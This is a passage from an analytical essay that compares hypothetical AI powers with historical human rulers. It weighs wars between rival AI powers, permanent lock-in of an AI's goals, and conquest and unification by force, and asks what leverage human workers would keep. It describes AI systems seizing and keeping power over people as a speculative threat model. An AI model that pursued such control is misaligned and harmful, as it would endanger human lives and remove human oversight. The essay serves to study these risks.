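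The proposal also conflicts with the hope that humans will stay powerful because they own everything, since AI systems with property rights could save and invest too. Rival AI powers might respect human property if they relied on the same courts when dealing with each other and feared a reputation for breaking promises. But they could agree on laws that left people out. In California, courts that enforced settlers' property rights gave Native people almost no protection.

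### Where does the comparison with human rulers fail?

Premodern wars were terrible but local. When the Mongols destroyed Merv, farmers in the Yangzi delta could keep planting rice. AI powers at war could wreck power grids and water systems on several continents, and with nuclear weapons they could damage harvests everywhere. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause a famine that would kill more than five billion people, most of them outside those two countries. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

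Kings also depended on harvests, but an AI power with its own reactors could survive years without one, so it would have less reason to avoid such a war. Survivors of Europe's early modern wars had more land each, but human survivors of this one couldn't count on that, because the land might grow little or the winner might take it. This makes both rivalry and unification by force more dangerous than they were in the past.

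A second difference is that an AI power might never decay. Dynasties weakened as emperors died, officials stole and generals rebelled. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could avoid these problems. AI systems don't age, and they could store exact records of their goals and check later copies against them. Institutions built on such systems could therefore pursue the same aims for millions of years. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* suggests that the parts of an AI could share the goals of the whole at all times, which no emperor could expect of his officials.

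This only shows that such stability might be possible. Copies that did different work might still come to disagree, and the first version might have faults that it then preserved. If an AI power did last, people would be spared collapses like those that killed so many in China, but if it were cruel, they could never hope to outlive it.

Several AI powers could also become permanent. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a future in which defence stays easier than attack indefinitely, so whoever first settled a star system could keep it forever. Rival AI powers might then fight no wars, but people under the worst of them couldn't expect a better one to rescue them.

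AI powers might also want things that no king wanted. Even a cruel king wanted people to rule, praise him and fight for his heirs. An AI power might want only to run as many computers as possible, and people would then compete with it for land and electricity. But it might have no pride to avenge and no favourites to reward with slaves. Unlike Qianlong, an AI power that didn't care about submission might ignore people who posed no threat.

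Developers are also trying to train AI systems to care about people. Even partial success could matter a great deal if keeping people alive took only a small share of an AI power's resources, as it soon does in the example where it takes a fixed 10 units. The AI power could then protect people it had no use for, whether or not it had rivals. We can learn little from history about how likely this is, because all past rulers were human.

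### Which dangers and protections carry over?

Of the dangers in this history, conquest applies best to AI powers, because it comes from rivals' fear of each other and doesn't depend on whether they need subjects. People alive when AI powers took control, or when one was defeating the others, would suffer even if their descendants lived in peace. Bostrom notes that forcing a singleton on a world with other strong powers could be harmful, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be harmful too.

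An overwhelmingly strong conqueror might kill fewer people. Many local leaders probably allied with the Inca instead of fighting them, and the Mongols took the Yangzi delta with relatively little bloodshed. But these conquerors wanted the survivors' work and taxes. An AI power that wanted neither would have less reason to accept a surrender.

People could also be caught between AI powers without living near a border. The first targets might be data centres, power stations and chip factories, and the people who work in or near them. Each AI power might suspect its human workers of serving the other, as Stalin's police suspected citizens with Polish surnames. Unification could end this danger, but it would also end people's chance to play one side off against the other, a chance the Great Lakes peoples lost when their last rival patron withdrew.

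Being useful would help people most if they could also leave. An electrician who keeps a data centre running can demand better treatment if a rival would hire her and her rulers can't stop her from going. If they can stop her, her skills may only give them a reason to guard her more closely, as Russian landlords' need for workers helped turn peasants into serfs. Under a single AI power, she would have no rival to go to. She and other workers could still refuse to make repairs, but that would work only if enough of them acted together before machines could do the job.
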